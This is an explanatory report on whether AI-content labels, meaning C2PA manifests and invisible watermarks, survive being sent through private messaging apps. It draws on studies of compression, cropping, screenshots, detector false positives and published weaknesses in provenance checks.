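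Asking a chatbot whether media is AI-made is no more dependable. Ahmed (2026) reports in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that most of the chatbots in the Brennan Center's tests couldn't identify AI-made media, even when they had created it themselves.

In August 2026, Google announced that users would be able to remove the visible watermark from AI content, according to *Google will now allow users to remove visible watermarks from AI content* (Bonk, 2026). The invisible SynthID watermark stays, so someone who receives one of these pictures in a chat without the visible mark would need software to learn that it was made with AI.

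A rough calculation gives the ceiling for AI labels:

largest share that could carry an AI label = share that is AI-made × share of AI-made items with a mark

| Starting point | If 38% of AI items have marks | If all of them do |
|---|---|---|
| All images in the Uttar Pradesh chats, 2024 | 0.4% | 1.1% |
| BOOM's fact-checks, 2025 | 8% | 20.5% |

The middle column assumes that AI items come evenly from the 50 generators in the audit, which is surely wrong. It also applies an audit of image generators to BOOM's videos. The right-hand column is a firmer limit. Even if every AI tool marked everything it made and no app removed the marks, AI labels would be irrelevant to about four in five of the claims BOOM checked in 2025.

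### Signed photographs are scarcer still

Provenance marks can help identify edited and miscaptioned pictures only if genuine photographs carry them, and few do, even on news sites. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* reports that Metawatch, a project that checks images from news sites for manifests, had found 15 manifests among 6,845 images (0.22%) by July 2026. Thirteen were valid, one had an expired certificate, and one no longer matched its image because someone had changed the image after signing.

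Very few of the 15 manifests could help authenticate a news photo. OpenAI had signed six, Adobe three and Canva two, and the other four were IPTC's own, on its website. None of the signers was a camera maker, though an Adobe manifest can include an earlier record from a camera. The share was higher in May, at 0.09%, but with so few manifests, a handful of extra images could explain the rise.

Metawatch examines pictures as news sites publish them, and a site's software may strip a picture's manifest before publication. The figure therefore doesn't measure how many photographers use cameras that sign their pictures. But the published copy is what matters when someone saves a picture from the site and sends it to a family group.

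The shortage also affects what people can infer from a missing manifest. Suppose a third of AI pictures and 0.22% of genuine photographs had manifests. Then 67% of AI pictures and 99.8% of genuine ones would have no manifest, so an AI picture would be about two-thirds as likely as a genuine one to lack one. A missing manifest would then be mild evidence that a picture was genuine, the opposite of what IPTC hopes people will one day be able to conclude.

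## What happens to a signed manifest when a file is sent?

Suppose the politician picture is one of the few with a manifest, and the copy on the woman's phone is unchanged since the generator signed it. Whether the manifest reaches her brother depends largely on how she sends the picture, as a photo or as a document, and she probably makes that choice without thinking.

### From her gallery to his screen

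Sending a picture as a photo usually involves these steps:

1. She picks the picture from her gallery. The client makes a working copy and leaves the original alone.
2. The client decodes the copy into pixels and shrinks it if it is larger than the app allows.
3. It compresses the pixels into a new JPEG file.
4. It leaves out most or all of the original's metadata. This takes no special effort, because the new file starts with none.
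5. It encrypts the new file, uploads it to a server, and sends the family group a message with the keys and the file's address.
6. Her brother's client downloads the file, decrypts it and displays the picture.
7. If he forwards the picture, his client sends another chat the keys and an address, probably for the same stored file.

The manifest stops being useful at steps 3 and 4, before encryption begins.

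*Multimedia Distribution Process Tracking for Android and iOS* (Jeon, Heo and colleagues, 2023) measured how 2020 versions of 13 messaging and social apps changed pictures and videos, to help investigators work out which apps illegally filmed material had passed through. WhatsApp reduced a 4032×3024 photo, a standard size for a phone camera, to 1600×1200 pixels, discarding about 84% of them. Telegram reduced it to 1280×960, discarding about 90%. Signal shrank the same size of photo to 1536×1152 on an iPhone but kept the full resolution on Android. WhatsApp has since added a higher-quality photo option, so its current sizes may be different.

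Compressing a picture again changes its bytes, which breaks its hard binding even if its dimensions stay the same. Bertini, Sharma and Montesi (2020), in *Are Social Networks Watermarking Us or Are We (Unawarely) Watermarking Ourself?*, tested 13 networks and found that every photo they shared through WhatsApp or Telegram came out with a different file hash. Their test images included some of only 640×480 pixels, well below either app's limit.

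Apps often rewrite videos too. In the tests by Jeon and colleagues, WhatsApp reduced a 1920×1080 video from an iPhone to 848×480, and Signal reduced it to 568×320, but the Android versions of Discord and Wickr Me sent the original video unmodified.

The researchers also sent videos through two apps in succession. An iPhone video sent through Facebook Messenger and then WhatsApp kept Messenger's 1280×720 resolution but lost the tag identifying Messenger's encoder. WhatsApp had apparently written a new file without reducing the resolution. So even if a video's manifest survives one app, the next can destroy it.

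### A missing manifest and a mismatched one

A manifest usually sits inside the file it describes, so its hard binding can't cover the whole file, because the hash would have to include itself. The signing software lists the byte ranges to skip, including the manifest's own, and hashes the rest. A validator skips the same ranges when it checks the hash.

A client that rewrites a picture can delete the manifest or copy it into the new file, which no longer matches the hash in the manifest.

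If the client deletes the manifest, a validator can report only that it found no Content Credentials, which C2PA doesn't treat as an error. IPTC describes the metadata as "removable by design" because many tools and platforms have legitimate reasons to remove it. Android Authority's *It's surprisingly easy to remove Google's digital AI watermark* (2025) describes a test on a photo that the Pixel 10 Pro had enhanced with generative AI. After the reporter deleted only the manifest, neither Google Photos nor the Content Credentials website indicated that AI had been used, although the ordinary camera metadata was still there.

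If the client copies the old manifest across, the signature is still good because nobody has changed the signed claim, but the hash comparison fails. The Content Authenticity Initiative, an Adobe-founded group that publishes software for the standard, lists the error code as "assertion.dataHash.mismatch" in its guide *Validating manifests*. C2PA software must then treat the manifest as invalid. According to Docs.rs' *c2pa 0.80.2*, a manifest is valid only if it is well formed and passes its cryptographic checks, and trusted only if the signer's certificate also leads back to a recognised authority.

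What people see depends on the app. When Android Authority moved a manifest from one photo to another, the Content Credentials website described the result as "tampered with". Google Photos displayed "media information missing, modified, or unrecognized", without specifying which. Young and colleagues recommend classifying such a file as "Media Modified" and give it their lowest confidence rating.

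A messaging app that rewrites a file would do more harm by copying the old manifest into it than by deleting the manifest. Deletion leaves the recipient with no provenance information, but a mismatched manifest triggers a warning whether a forger altered the picture or WhatsApp merely shrank it. IPTC acknowledges that validators can't distinguish malicious changes from innocent ones. Nearly every honestly signed photo would therefore arrive with a warning, while a fake that never had a manifest would arrive without one. People would soon learn to ignore the warnings or, worse, to distrust signed photos.

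A messaging client could instead add a new manifest that records the change, as C2PA's implementation guidance recommends, but the client would need its own signing key. If an earlier program changed the file without recording it, a later program can still sign the result, though the file's history will lack the earlier change. C2PA (2025) says people can then judge the file by its latest signer.

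### What tests of each app found

Sending a picture as a document avoids the problem because the client doesn't resize or compress it. *Forensic Value of Exif Data*, a 2025 study of transfer methods including WhatsApp, Telegram and Signal, reports that document modes kept every Exif field and left the file hash unchanged. The study measured Exif data rather than manifests, but an unchanged hash means that every byte arrived, including those of any manifest in the file.

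The evidence on other apps is patchier. For iMessage, it comes from TraceMute, a metadata-removal vendor with an interest in alarming people about what their photos reveal. *Google Messages just made it easier to spot AI-edited photos* (Sood, 2026) reports that Google Messages has displayed manifests on Android since September 2026, so some files must be reaching recipients intact.

| App and mode | What happens to a picture | Does a valid manifest arrive? | Source and date |
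|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp, photo | Client shrinks it, changes its hash and removes most metadata | No | Jeon and colleagues, 2020 app versions; Bertini and colleagues, 2020; Citizen Evidence Lab, 2020 |
| WhatsApp, document | Hash and Exif stay the same | Yes | *Forensic Value of Exif Data*, 2025 |
| Telegram, photo | Client shrinks it and changes its hash | No | Jeon and colleagues, 2020 app versions; Bertini and colleagues, 2020 |
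| Telegram, file | Hash and Exif stay the same | Yes | *Forensic Value of Exif Data*, 2025 |
| Signal, photo | Client re-encodes it and removes Exif | Probably not | TraceMute, undated |
| iMessage | Original metadata stays | Possibly | TraceMute, undated |
| Google Messages | App can display a manifest | At least sometimes | Sood, September 2026 |

The Signal row is better supported than its source alone would make it, because Straight Arrow News also reported that Signal removes metadata by default. The iMessage row has no second report behind it. An app that keeps Exif data may still change the file's bytes, because it can recompress a picture and copy the Exif fields into the new file. A manifest copied that way would no longer match the file.

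The tests of photo mode are six years old and the apps have changed since, but there is little reason to expect better results today. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, a review published in October 2026, still lists re-encoding, screenshots and most upload routes among the processes that strip Content Credentials.

Document mode preserves the manifest, but few people would use it for a family picture. According to Citizen Evidence Lab, a picture sent this way has no thumbnail in the chat and uses more data. On an iPhone, the sender first had to save the picture as a file. Document mode also can't restore a manifest that someone else's app has already removed.

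Adobe's *C2PA metadata*, a help page for its marketing software, says that when a company sends a picture through WhatsApp, the recipient can download it with the manifest intact. The company adds the picture to a message template in its Meta business account, and Adobe's software sends the message from there. No phone app shrinks the picture before it is sent, so both Adobe's claim and the WhatsApp results can be true.

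If Adobe is right, the route also helps to show where the manifest is lost. The customer presumably receives the message in the ordinary WhatsApp app, so that app must be able to download a picture without destroying its manifest. That fits the sequence above, in which the sender's client rewrites the picture. But Adobe is describing its own product and reports no test results. It also doesn't mention WhatsApp displaying the manifest. The customer would have to download the picture and open it in separate software.

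### Why apps remove metadata

The case for removing metadata is strongest for people whose safety depends on staying anonymous. Suppose a bystander films police beating a protester and sends the video to a journalist, who passes it to colleagues, one of whom posts it in an open group. If the original metadata is still attached, everyone in that group can find out where and when the bystander filmed, and with what phone. Citizen Evidence Lab, which wants investigators to receive metadata, warns them that time, place and device details together can expose the person who filmed, and advises them to get that person's agreement first.

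Location data can also expose ordinary users. In photos of children, it can show their home address and which playground they use. Few people would think to check for it before sending a holiday picture.

A manifest can reveal more than the photo alone. In an example from the C2PA specification, a camera's manifest contains information about the camera and a thumbnail of the photo. If someone later crops a face out of the photo with an editor that preserves this manifest, the thumbnail could still show the face.

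The signature could also link a person's photos together. If a phone signed everything with the same key, anyone who had one photo from a known person could recognise that person's anonymous photos. Google designed the Pixel 10 to prevent this. The phone signs each photo with a new key that it never reuses, according to the security news site Red Hot Cyber. The Pixel 10 was also the first range of phones to attach Content Credentials to every photo from its camera app, according to *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* (Lynch and Hanna, 2025). People with other phones will be protected only if their manufacturers do something similar.

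However, removing metadata doesn't make a photo anonymous. Tiny imperfections in a camera's sensor leave a faint pattern in every picture it takes. In a test with 8,400 pictures from six phones, Bertini and colleagues used this pattern to match pictures to phones, and the method succeeded on all 13 networks despite the compression. An investigator with other photos from the bystander's phone might therefore identify it without metadata. Members of a family group are unlikely to try this, so removing metadata still protects people from their most likely recipients.

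These arguments apply mainly to camera photos. The politician picture has no photographer whose location could be revealed, and its manifest lists an image generator. Deleting that manifest does little to protect the woman's family, and it removes the one piece of information that might have stopped her brother from believing the picture. WhatsApp's photo mode discards the records for both camera photos and generated images anyway.

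### Does forwarding cause further loss?

WhatsApp clients probably don't rewrite a picture each time a user forwards it. If they did, a manifest would have to survive dozens of rewrites to travel through a large cascade.

The August 2024 version of WhatsApp's encryption white paper doesn't mention forwarding in its section on attachments, but the procedure it describes would allow the app to reuse a stored file. The message that reaches the brother contains everything his client needs to fetch and decrypt the picture. His client could copy those details into a message to another chat without uploading the picture again.

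WhatsApp's European privacy policy strongly suggests that forwarding a file reuses the encrypted copy already on the company's servers. When someone forwards media, the company temporarily stores the encrypted file to deliver "additional forwards" more efficiently. Each new upload uses fresh random keys, so a stored file can only help with later forwards if the clients pass on the original keys. *What's Up with WhatsApp?* also reports an informal experiment that supports this, in which forwarding a large attachment was noticeably quicker than uploading it again.

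A manifest is at risk when someone first sends a picture and each time someone re-uploads it, but probably not when people forward it. Forwards of the woman's message will lack the manifest if she sends the picture as a photo, but should all include it if she sends it as a document. This may change after WhatsApp deletes the stored file, because a client would then have to upload its own copy and might compress it again.

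A simple cascade shows how much re-uploads could matter. Each group passes the picture to four others, and this continues for five rounds, which is slightly larger than the average tree that Liu and colleagues estimated for misinformation. The tree has 1,365 groups in all. If the first group has a labelled copy and each hop loses the label with probability p, the expected share of groups that receive a labelled copy is

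[1 + 4(1 − p) + (4(1 − p))² + … + (4(1 − p))⁵] ÷ 1,365

| Round | Groups | Expected with label, p = 0.1 | Expected with label, p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 3.6 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 16 | 13 | 8 |
| 3 | 64 | 47 | 22 |
| 4 | 256 | 168 | 61 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 605 | 172 |
| All | 1,365 | 837 (61%) | 267 (20%) |

If forwards are harmless and every re-upload destroys the manifest, p is the share of hops that are re-uploads. If one hop in ten is a re-upload, 61% of the groups would still receive the label. At three in ten, only about 20% would. The real share is hard to measure because re-uploaded pictures look like new material.

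These are averages, and individual cascades would vary widely. A re-upload in the first round removes the label from a branch of 341 groups, a quarter of the tree, while one in the last round affects a single group. The example also assumes that the manifest reaches the first group. If the first sender used photo mode, none of the 1,365 groups would get a manifest, even if everyone afterwards used the forward function.

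### Google Messages displays the record

Google Messages, the texting app on many Android phones, is an example of a private messaging app that can show recipients information from a manifest. To find it, the recipient presses and holds the message, taps "Info" and scrolls down to "How this was made". According to Sood, the section can show that a camera or microphone captured the file, or that someone edited it with AI tools or other tools. If the manifest records an edit but not whether AI was involved, the app labels the file as possibly edited with AI tools. The feature covers photos, videos and audio.

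A file without a compatible manifest has no "How this was made" section. Sood stresses that the missing section doesn't mean the file is authentic or unedited. The feature doesn't work in the web version of Google Messages. Because the information is inside a menu, mostly people who are already suspicious enough to look will see it.

Sood doesn't discuss encrypted chats or forwarding. Encryption alone shouldn't stop the feature from working, because the app reads the manifest on the recipient's phone. The feature should also work after forwarding if the app sends the same bytes. If the app compresses the picture again, the next recipient will see an error or no label. Sending one signed photo through an encrypted chat and then forwarding it would settle both questions.

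People who use other apps can check a picture in Google Photos, though this is clumsier. Google's help page describes the same "How this was made" section on both Android and iPhones. If the brother received a picture as a WhatsApp document, he could save it and check that section. A picture sent in WhatsApp's photo mode would no longer have a manifest.

### Can people rely on a manifest that arrives?

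*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, April 2026) argues that C2PA manifests aren't yet reliable enough for journalism, legal evidence or financial disclosures, even when they arrive intact. It examines versions 2.2 to 2.4 of the C2PA specification, along with cameras and validators that use it. One of the security researchers works at the NSA, which issued some of the official guidance on Content Credentials.

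The researchers' most worrying example for private chats is a photo with a false location. Google's Pixel 10 Pro puts a photo's GPS coordinates in an exclusion range, a part of the file that the hard binding skips, so that people can remove their location later without invalidating the signature. This also lets anyone replace the coordinates with false ones. The researchers did this to a photo, and a C2PA-certified validator displayed the false location without a warning.

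Dates have a similar weakness. A separate timestamp authority certifies when a file was signed, but nothing in the signed data refers to the timestamp. Golaszewski and colleagues replaced the timestamp on a signed image, and validators displayed the new date without noting that it might not be the original. This undermines one of the best uses for camera manifests, exposing real footage with a false caption, such as footage of a dog attack in Thailand that people shared as if it were from Delhi.

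The researchers also found problems with stolen or misused signing keys. Adam Horshack had demonstrated how to make a Nikon Z6 III camera sign an AI-generated image, and Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, Adobe's validator still accepted the signature, while another certified validator rejected it. Neither tool displayed the revocation.

C2PA made revocation checks optional to protect privacy. When the specification allows a check, the validator has to query a server about the certificate, which reveals to the server's operator that someone is looking at a file signed with it. Because a Pixel uses a new key for every photo, such a query could identify the exact photo. In an encrypted chat, that would leak some of what the encryption is supposed to hide. Golaszewski and colleagues recommend letting validators download whole lists of revoked certificates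 instead and check them on the phone, but the specification currently forbids such lists. They would suit private messaging better, though they could become long if every photo had its own certificate.

Golaszewski and colleagues say that Google adopted some of their suggestions in the Pixel 10 Pro, and that C2PA adopted some in version 2.3 of its specification, from January 2026. They say version 2.4, released in April, addressed none of their concerns.

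The flaws matter more when a manifest is meant to prove that a photo is genuine than when it is meant to show that an image is AI-generated. Someone who wants to hide that the politician picture came from an AI generator doesn't need to forge a timestamp or steal a key. Deleting the manifest is easier, and WhatsApp's photo mode removes it automatically. But a forged camera signature could make a fake more convincing than it would be without one.

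A manifest can also stop passing validation as it ages. According to the C2PA specification, a camera's manifest "would remain valid indefinitely", but Golaszewski and colleagues found a signed image from a pilot programme by Arizona's Secretary of State that passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. They attribute such failures partly to expired certificates. Some misinformation returns to private chats year after year, so even if every app preserved a file's manifest, it might no longer pass validation when the file resurfaced.

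## Do invisible watermarks survive compression, cropping and screenshots?

WhatsApp's photo mode discards the politician picture's manifest, but an invisible watermark is part of the image itself, so it could still reach the brother. In laboratory tests, the best watermarks survive almost all ordinary compression and resizing. Cropping defeats some of them, and there is much less evidence on screenshots, filmed screens and real messaging apps.

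### How a message gets into the pixels

Most recent systems use two neural networks, an encoder and a decoder. Fernandez (2025), in *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI*, explains the usual design. The encoder takes a picture and a message of n bits and produces a faint pattern. Software then adds the pattern to the pixels:

marked picture = original picture + α × pattern

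The number α sets the strength of the watermark. A higher value usually makes the message easier to recover, but it also makes the pattern easier to see. The decoder takes a picture and outputs n numbers, one for each bit of the message. A positive number counts as a 1 and a negative number as a 0.

Engineers train the encoder and decoder networks together. The encoder marks a picture, the training software damages it with JPEG compression, a crop or a rotation, and the decoder tries to extract the message from the result. The software then adjusts both networks to reduce the visible difference between the original and marked pictures, and the difference between the original and extracted messages. Training therefore favours patterns that survive the kinds of damage it includes, but does not guarantee that they will survive other kinds.

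Google's SynthID works this way for images. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google had used it on more than ten billion images and video frames by October 2025. The encoder marks a picture after it has been generated, so Google can use one watermark and one detector for all its image generators. The decoder first checks whether there is a watermark, and reading the message is a separate step.

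### Could the match be a coincidence?

A decoder outputs n bits for any picture, including a holiday photo that nobody marked. One way to tell the difference is to compare those bits with the message the generator is known to use. On an unmarked picture, each bit should match about half the time, like a coin toss. The probability that at least k of the n bits match by chance is then

P = [C(n, k) + C(n, k+1) + … + C(n, n)] ÷ 2ⁿ

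where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k bits out of n. Take a message of 10 bits and require at least 9 matches. There are ten ways to match exactly 9 bits and one way to match all 10, so P is 11 ÷ 1,024, or about 1.1%. That would be far too many false alarms for an app that checks every picture, but longer messages do much better. Here are the figures for 100 bits:

| Matching bits, out of 100 | Probability on an unmarked picture |
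|---|---|
| 50 or more | 54% |
| 60 or more | 2.8% |
| 70 or more | about 1 in 25,000 |
| 74 or more | about 1 in 1.2 million |
| 80 or more | about 1 in 1.8 billion |

In *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026) allow at most one false match in a million tries. That requires at least 74 of 100 bits to match, or 167 of 256. If the politician picture carries a 100-bit message and WhatsApp's compression flips 20 of the bits, the 80 that still match are more than the 74 needed to detect the watermark.

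The formula depends on the coin-toss assumption, and researchers disagree about how safe that is. Gowal and colleagues reject it, citing earlier evidence that bits from unmarked pictures don't behave like fair coins. They instead set their threshold by running the detector on a large collection of unmarked pictures. Kazempourradi and colleagues found that the bits from their unmarked pictures followed the formula closely, but they had only 85 pictures. They calculate that they would need 3,688 pictures with no false matches to show that the false-match rate is below even one in 1,000. Testing on a large collection, as Gowal and colleagues did, is safer for an app with billions of users.

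Even a low false-positive rate can produce many wrong labels when watermarked images are rare, as they are in private chats. Suppose 0.4% of images have an AI watermark, the rough estimate for Uttar Pradesh if 38% of AI images were marked. Among a million images, a detector that caught every watermark and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the other images would produce about 4,000 correct labels and 1,000 false ones, so one label in five would be wrong. With a false-positive rate of one in a million, it would produce about one false label.

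Some detectors don't compare the bits they extract with a known message. TrustMark, an open watermark published by Adobe, adds extra bits that let its decoder repair errors, and the decoder reports a watermark whenever the repair succeeds. Random bits are often close enough to a valid message to be repaired. Kazempourradi and colleagues ran four versions of TrustMark on unmarked images, both untouched and after mild changes. Depending on the version, 6% to 15% of the images produced at least one false detection. The false detections disappeared when the researchers compared the bits with an expected message instead.

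### Video, sound and text

Video gives the decoder more data than a single image because it can average its output over many frames, but compression makes detection harder because codecs such as H.264 discard faint detail. Kazempourradi and colleagues tested two open watermarks, Pixel Seal and Video Seal, on six short clips at a typical H.264 setting. At default strength, both kept more than 98% of their bits on average, and every clip passed the match test. Increasing the strength doesn't always help, since Video Seal was less reliable at its highest setting than at a moderate one after every kind of damage they tried. Six clips are too few to rank the methods, and WhatsApp's old reduction from 1920×1080 to 848×480 was slightly harsher than anything in the test.

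Audio watermarks often carry shorter messages, such as AudioSeal's 16 bits. A perfect match with a 16-bit message would happen by chance once in 65,536 tries, so the detector needs a separate score for whether a watermark is present. Kazempourradi and colleagues found that AudioSeal kept 99.7% of its bits after ordinary MP3 compression. When sound was reduced to telephone quality, one version of AudioSeal kept nearly every bit, but the other fell to chance because most of its signal was at pitches that telephone-quality sound leaves out. The watermark tests covered MP3 and AAC but not Opus, a codec common in voice messages.

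A text watermark has to be in the choice of words, because text has no pixels to adjust. In one method that Fernandez describes, a secret key and the preceding words divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, and the language model chooses green words more often. A detector with the key counts the green words. Susser, Thickstun and Vidan (2026), in *From Forensics to Ecosystems*, explain that text takes weaker marks than pictures, sound or video because it leaves less room for random variation. Detection is even harder in short messages. If half the vocabulary is green, an unwatermarked five-word caption has a 1 in 32 chance of being entirely green, so a watermark can't reveal whether an AI model wrote a caption as short as "caught taking a bribe" under a picture.

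### Laboratory tests on pictures

The best published results are Google's own. Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O, a version of SynthID that Google offers to partners, along with several open watermarks. They marked 10,000 photographs and applied 30 kinds of change, at random strengths and then at the most severe strength in each range. They set each detector to flag 0.1% of unmarked pictures, averaged over the severe changes. The share of marked pictures that each detector caught was:

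| Change | SynthID-O | Watermark Anything | Video Seal 1.0 | TrustMark-Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All kinds, random strength | 99.98% | 91% | 89% | 79% |
| Loss of image quality, most severe | 99.99% | 99% | 99.98% | 99.99% |
| Spatial changes, most severe | 99.97% | 76% | 52% | 26% |
| Combinations, most severe | 98% | 56% | 31% | 21% |

All four watermarks survived loss of image quality almost perfectly. The open watermarks were less reliable when the picture's geometry changed, and less reliable still when several changes were combined. A watermark that survives compression and resizing separately can therefore fail when both are applied. Pictures sent through a messaging app may well undergo several changes, because the app shrinks and compresses them and the sender may have cropped them first.

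Kazempourradi and colleagues, who work for a provenance company, provide a check on the open watermarks but not on SynthID, because they tested only models that anyone can download. In their tests on 85 pictures, all the watermarks that met their standards survived compression, resizing, blur and changes of brightness. Crops separated them. After a crop that kept the middle half of each side, and so a quarter of the picture, the share of correct bits was:

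- 96% for Watermark Anything, which looks for the mark in each part of a picture separately
- 83% for Pixel Seal at a low strength, which is above its threshold of 65%
- about 50% for Video Seal and TrustMark, which is no better than guessing

Even a crop to 70% of each side left TrustMark with too few correct bits. If the woman cropped the picture of the politician to show only the hand and the envelope, the watermark's survival would depend mostly on which watermark design the generator used.

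The resizing tests don't quite cover what messaging apps do. The watermark benchmark shrank images to no less than half their original width and height, while the 2020 version of WhatsApp shrank a standard phone photo to 40% and Telegram shrank it to 32%. This probably matters less for AI pictures, which tend to start smaller. The ones Google generated to test image quality were 1536 pixels square, so WhatsApp would have had little need to shrink them. But most of the open watermarks did worst on the smallest images in the benchmark, apparently because there were fewer pixels to carry each bit.

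### Screenshots and filmed screens

A screenshot can damage a watermark slightly or seriously, depending on what is on the screen. If the picture fills the display, a screenshot mostly resizes it and perhaps adds a border. If the screenshot captures the chat instead, the picture becomes a small rectangle among message bubbles. A decoder designed for a watermark that fills the whole image must then handle a pattern of the wrong size in the wrong place.

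Screenshots simulated in the laboratory are often much simpler than real ones. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) simulates a screenshot by shrinking the image to 75%, compressing it as a JPEG and enlarging it again. This reproduces the loss of detail but not the message bubbles around the picture.

Kazempourradi and colleagues placed pictures inside a screenshot template as part of a tougher set of 35 changes, which also included a simulated photograph of a screen or print. They report separate screenshot results only for fingerprints. In that test, the best fingerprint found 18% of the originals, and simple perceptual hashes, which many companies use to match known images, found none. Across all 35 changes, at least one of the two methods, watermark or fingerprint, succeeded on 69% of the copies.

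Filming a screen adds a tilted angle, blur, glare and the camera's own noise. The StegaStamp watermark was designed for printed and re-photographed pictures, which shows that surviving a camera is possible in principle. But it had the most visible artefacts of the watermarks in Google's study, and after the most severe spatial changes the detector caught only about 15% of marked pictures. None of these studies reports a test of filming marked pictures on a real screen, so there is little basis for relying on a watermark in a clip filmed off a television with a phone.

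### What happens in real apps?

*SpecGuard* (2025) introduces a new watermark and reports a rare test outside the laboratory. The decoder recovered close to 99% of the bits from marked images that had been through X, Instagram and Facebook. This is encouraging because each platform processes uploads in its own way and the researchers could not control the settings. However, all three are public networks, and people in private chats may upload the same picture many times.

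None of these measurements was made on WhatsApp or Signal, and none covers repeated re-uploads of the same picture. Susser and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Sander and colleagues as evidence of how watermarks perform "in-the-wild", but that study's watermark, TextSeal, is for text from language models.

A watermark will probably survive being sent once through WhatsApp's photo mode, because watermarks withstand shrinking and compression better than other changes. The effect of repeated sends is harder to predict. Each upload after the first starts with an already weakened watermark, but compressing a JPEG again at the same quality usually does less damage than the first compression. Researchers could test this by sending a few hundred watermarked pictures through each app ten times and counting the correct bits after every round.

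Even an imperfect watermark could reach many more people than a manifest. In the earlier tree of 1,365 groups, 61% received a labelled copy when one hop in ten was a re-upload that destroyed the manifest. If we assume a watermark has a 90% chance of surviving each re-upload, only one hop in a hundred would remove it, and about 95% of the groups would receive a marked copy. The real chance of survival would probably fall with each re-upload.

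### Deliberate removal and forgery

The tests so far measure accidental damage. Someone who wants to hide that a picture came from AI will keep trying until the watermark is gone, and may accept a slightly worse picture. Kazempourradi and colleagues cite a mathematical proof that a determined person can remove watermarks embedded in the pixels. Gowal and colleagues accept that perfect security is impossible and say they aim to make attacks difficult and expensive.

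Forging a watermark means adding it to a picture the generator didn't make. Susser and colleagues point out that traditional watermarks had to be hard to forge because they were used to show that something was authentic, while AI watermarks mainly have to be hard to remove. But forgery still matters for AI labels, because it is another way to carry out the reversal attacks described earlier, which make a genuine photo look AI-generated.

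Companies can't fully repair a weak watermark after release. Gowal and colleagues note that a decoder is easy to update, but pictures already in circulation keep the old encoder's pattern. Detectors must therefore support old versions of the watermark for years, even if those versions have weaknesses.

### Who can hold the detector?

The brother's phone can show a label only if something runs the decoder on his picture. If the decoder is secret, it has to stay on the generator company's server, so his phone has to send the picture there. The company would then see a picture from an encrypted family chat, and if the app did this automatically, the company would see every picture the family received.

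If the decoder is on the phone, the picture stays private, but anyone can copy the decoder and study it. Fernandez explains that for most neural watermarks, the decoder is effectively the secret key. An attacker with a copy can make unlimited attempts to remove or forge a mark and learn immediately whether each one worked.

A public decoder would work on a picture sent by someone who isn't trying to hide anything. A deceiver who could defeat the watermark could also use a generator that doesn't add one. Forgery is a stronger objection to a public decoder, because the decoder would also help people attach false AI labels to real photographs, which they couldn't do just by switching generators.

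False positives add up when a phone checks for many watermarks. If it checked for 50 companies' watermarks, each with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it would wrongly flag about 5% of unmarked pictures, assuming the errors were independent. Different devices may also decode the same file slightly differently. Kazempourradi and colleagues decoded 13 files on a server and on an Apple laptop, and the results for two files differed by one or two bits because the machines converted colours differently. Such an error wouldn't affect a test that needs 167 matching bits out of 256, but it could spoil an identifier that has to be exactly right.

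Later sections consider private lookups and detectors inside apps. A watermark that remained secure even when everyone had the detector would avoid the dilemma.

### Can a watermark be public and hard to forge?

Fairoze and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tried to combine the strengths of digital signatures and neural watermarks. Anyone can check a digital signature, and forging one is practically impossible, but it breaks when the file changes. A neural watermark survives changes, but its decoder has to stay secret. Their scheme combines the two using an embedding, a list of numbers that describes how a picture looks and works as a fingerprint.

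To mark a picture, the generator:

1. computes the picture's embedding
2. signs the embedding with a secret key
3. hides the embedding and the signature in the pixels as the watermark's message.

To check it, the brother's phone:

1. extracts the embedding and the signature from the watermark
2. checks the signature with the generator's public key
3. computes a new embedding from the picture on the screen and compares it with the signed one.

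The signature stops a forger from inventing a message, and the comparison stops them from copying a real message into a different picture. The phone doesn't need a secret for any of its steps.

Fairoze and colleagues prove that the scheme works if its components work. The watermark must have room for both the signature and the embedding, and adding it must not change the embedding much. The finished mark survives only changes that both the watermark and the embedding tolerate. The most demanding assumption is that nobody can make two different pictures produce matching embeddings.

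Current embeddings fail that last condition. Fairoze and colleagues measured how well embeddings separate altered copies of a picture from unrelated pictures, using a score where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. One of the best models, SSCD, scored 0.986 on ordinary copies. After small deliberate changes to the pixels, it scored 0.057, so it nearly always rated unrelated pictures as more similar to the original than real copies were. Better models tended to be somewhat more robust, though the correlation was weak, and the researchers hope that general progress will help.

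Limited space in the watermark is also a problem, although Fairoze and colleagues expect engineers to solve it. A compact signature takes at least 384 bits at standard security, and a small fingerprint might take another 256. SynthID-O has room for 136 bits. A newer open watermark called ChunkySeal carries 1,024, but Kazempourradi and colleagues found that after ordinary JPEG compression, every bit was correct in only 3.5% of pictures. The watermark could instead hold a short reference to a database that stores the signature and fingerprint. The phone would then have to contact a server for each picture, and the check would fail whenever the server was offline.

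Even a working version would protect only against forgery. An attacker could still destroy the watermark, and Fairoze and colleagues know of no scheme that prevents this when the detector is public.

### Finding the lost manifest

A watermark used as a soft binding only has to carry an identifier, which points to a copy of the manifest stored online. C2PA's list of soft-binding methods had 53 entries in September 2026, made up of 44 watermarks and nine fingerprints.

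The recovered manifest's hard binding still won't match the file on the brother's phone, because WhatsApp has changed the file's bytes. C2PA doesn't allow a soft binding to replace a hard one, so his app could accurately report only that his picture appears to come from the signed one, not that it is unchanged.

Looking up an identifier is also harder than detecting a watermark, because a detector can tolerate many wrong bits, while a single wrong bit turns an identifier into a different one. After JPEG compression, Pixel Seal at a low strength passed the detection test on all 85 pictures in the benchmark, but every bit was correct in only 32% of them. TrustMark, at its default strength, used error correction to recover the complete identifier from all 85. A watermark that works well for AI labels can therefore be poor at recovering manifests unless its designers add error correction.

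Fingerprints can also recover manifests, even for old pictures that nobody watermarked. Kazempourradi and colleagues used them to search a registry of nearly 99,000 product photos and found that almost every method still worked after compression and resizing. When the photos were cropped to 70% of their width and height, Meta's widely used PDQ hash found none of the originals, while DINOv2-S, a small general-purpose neural network, found 91%.

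### When the wrong manifest comes back

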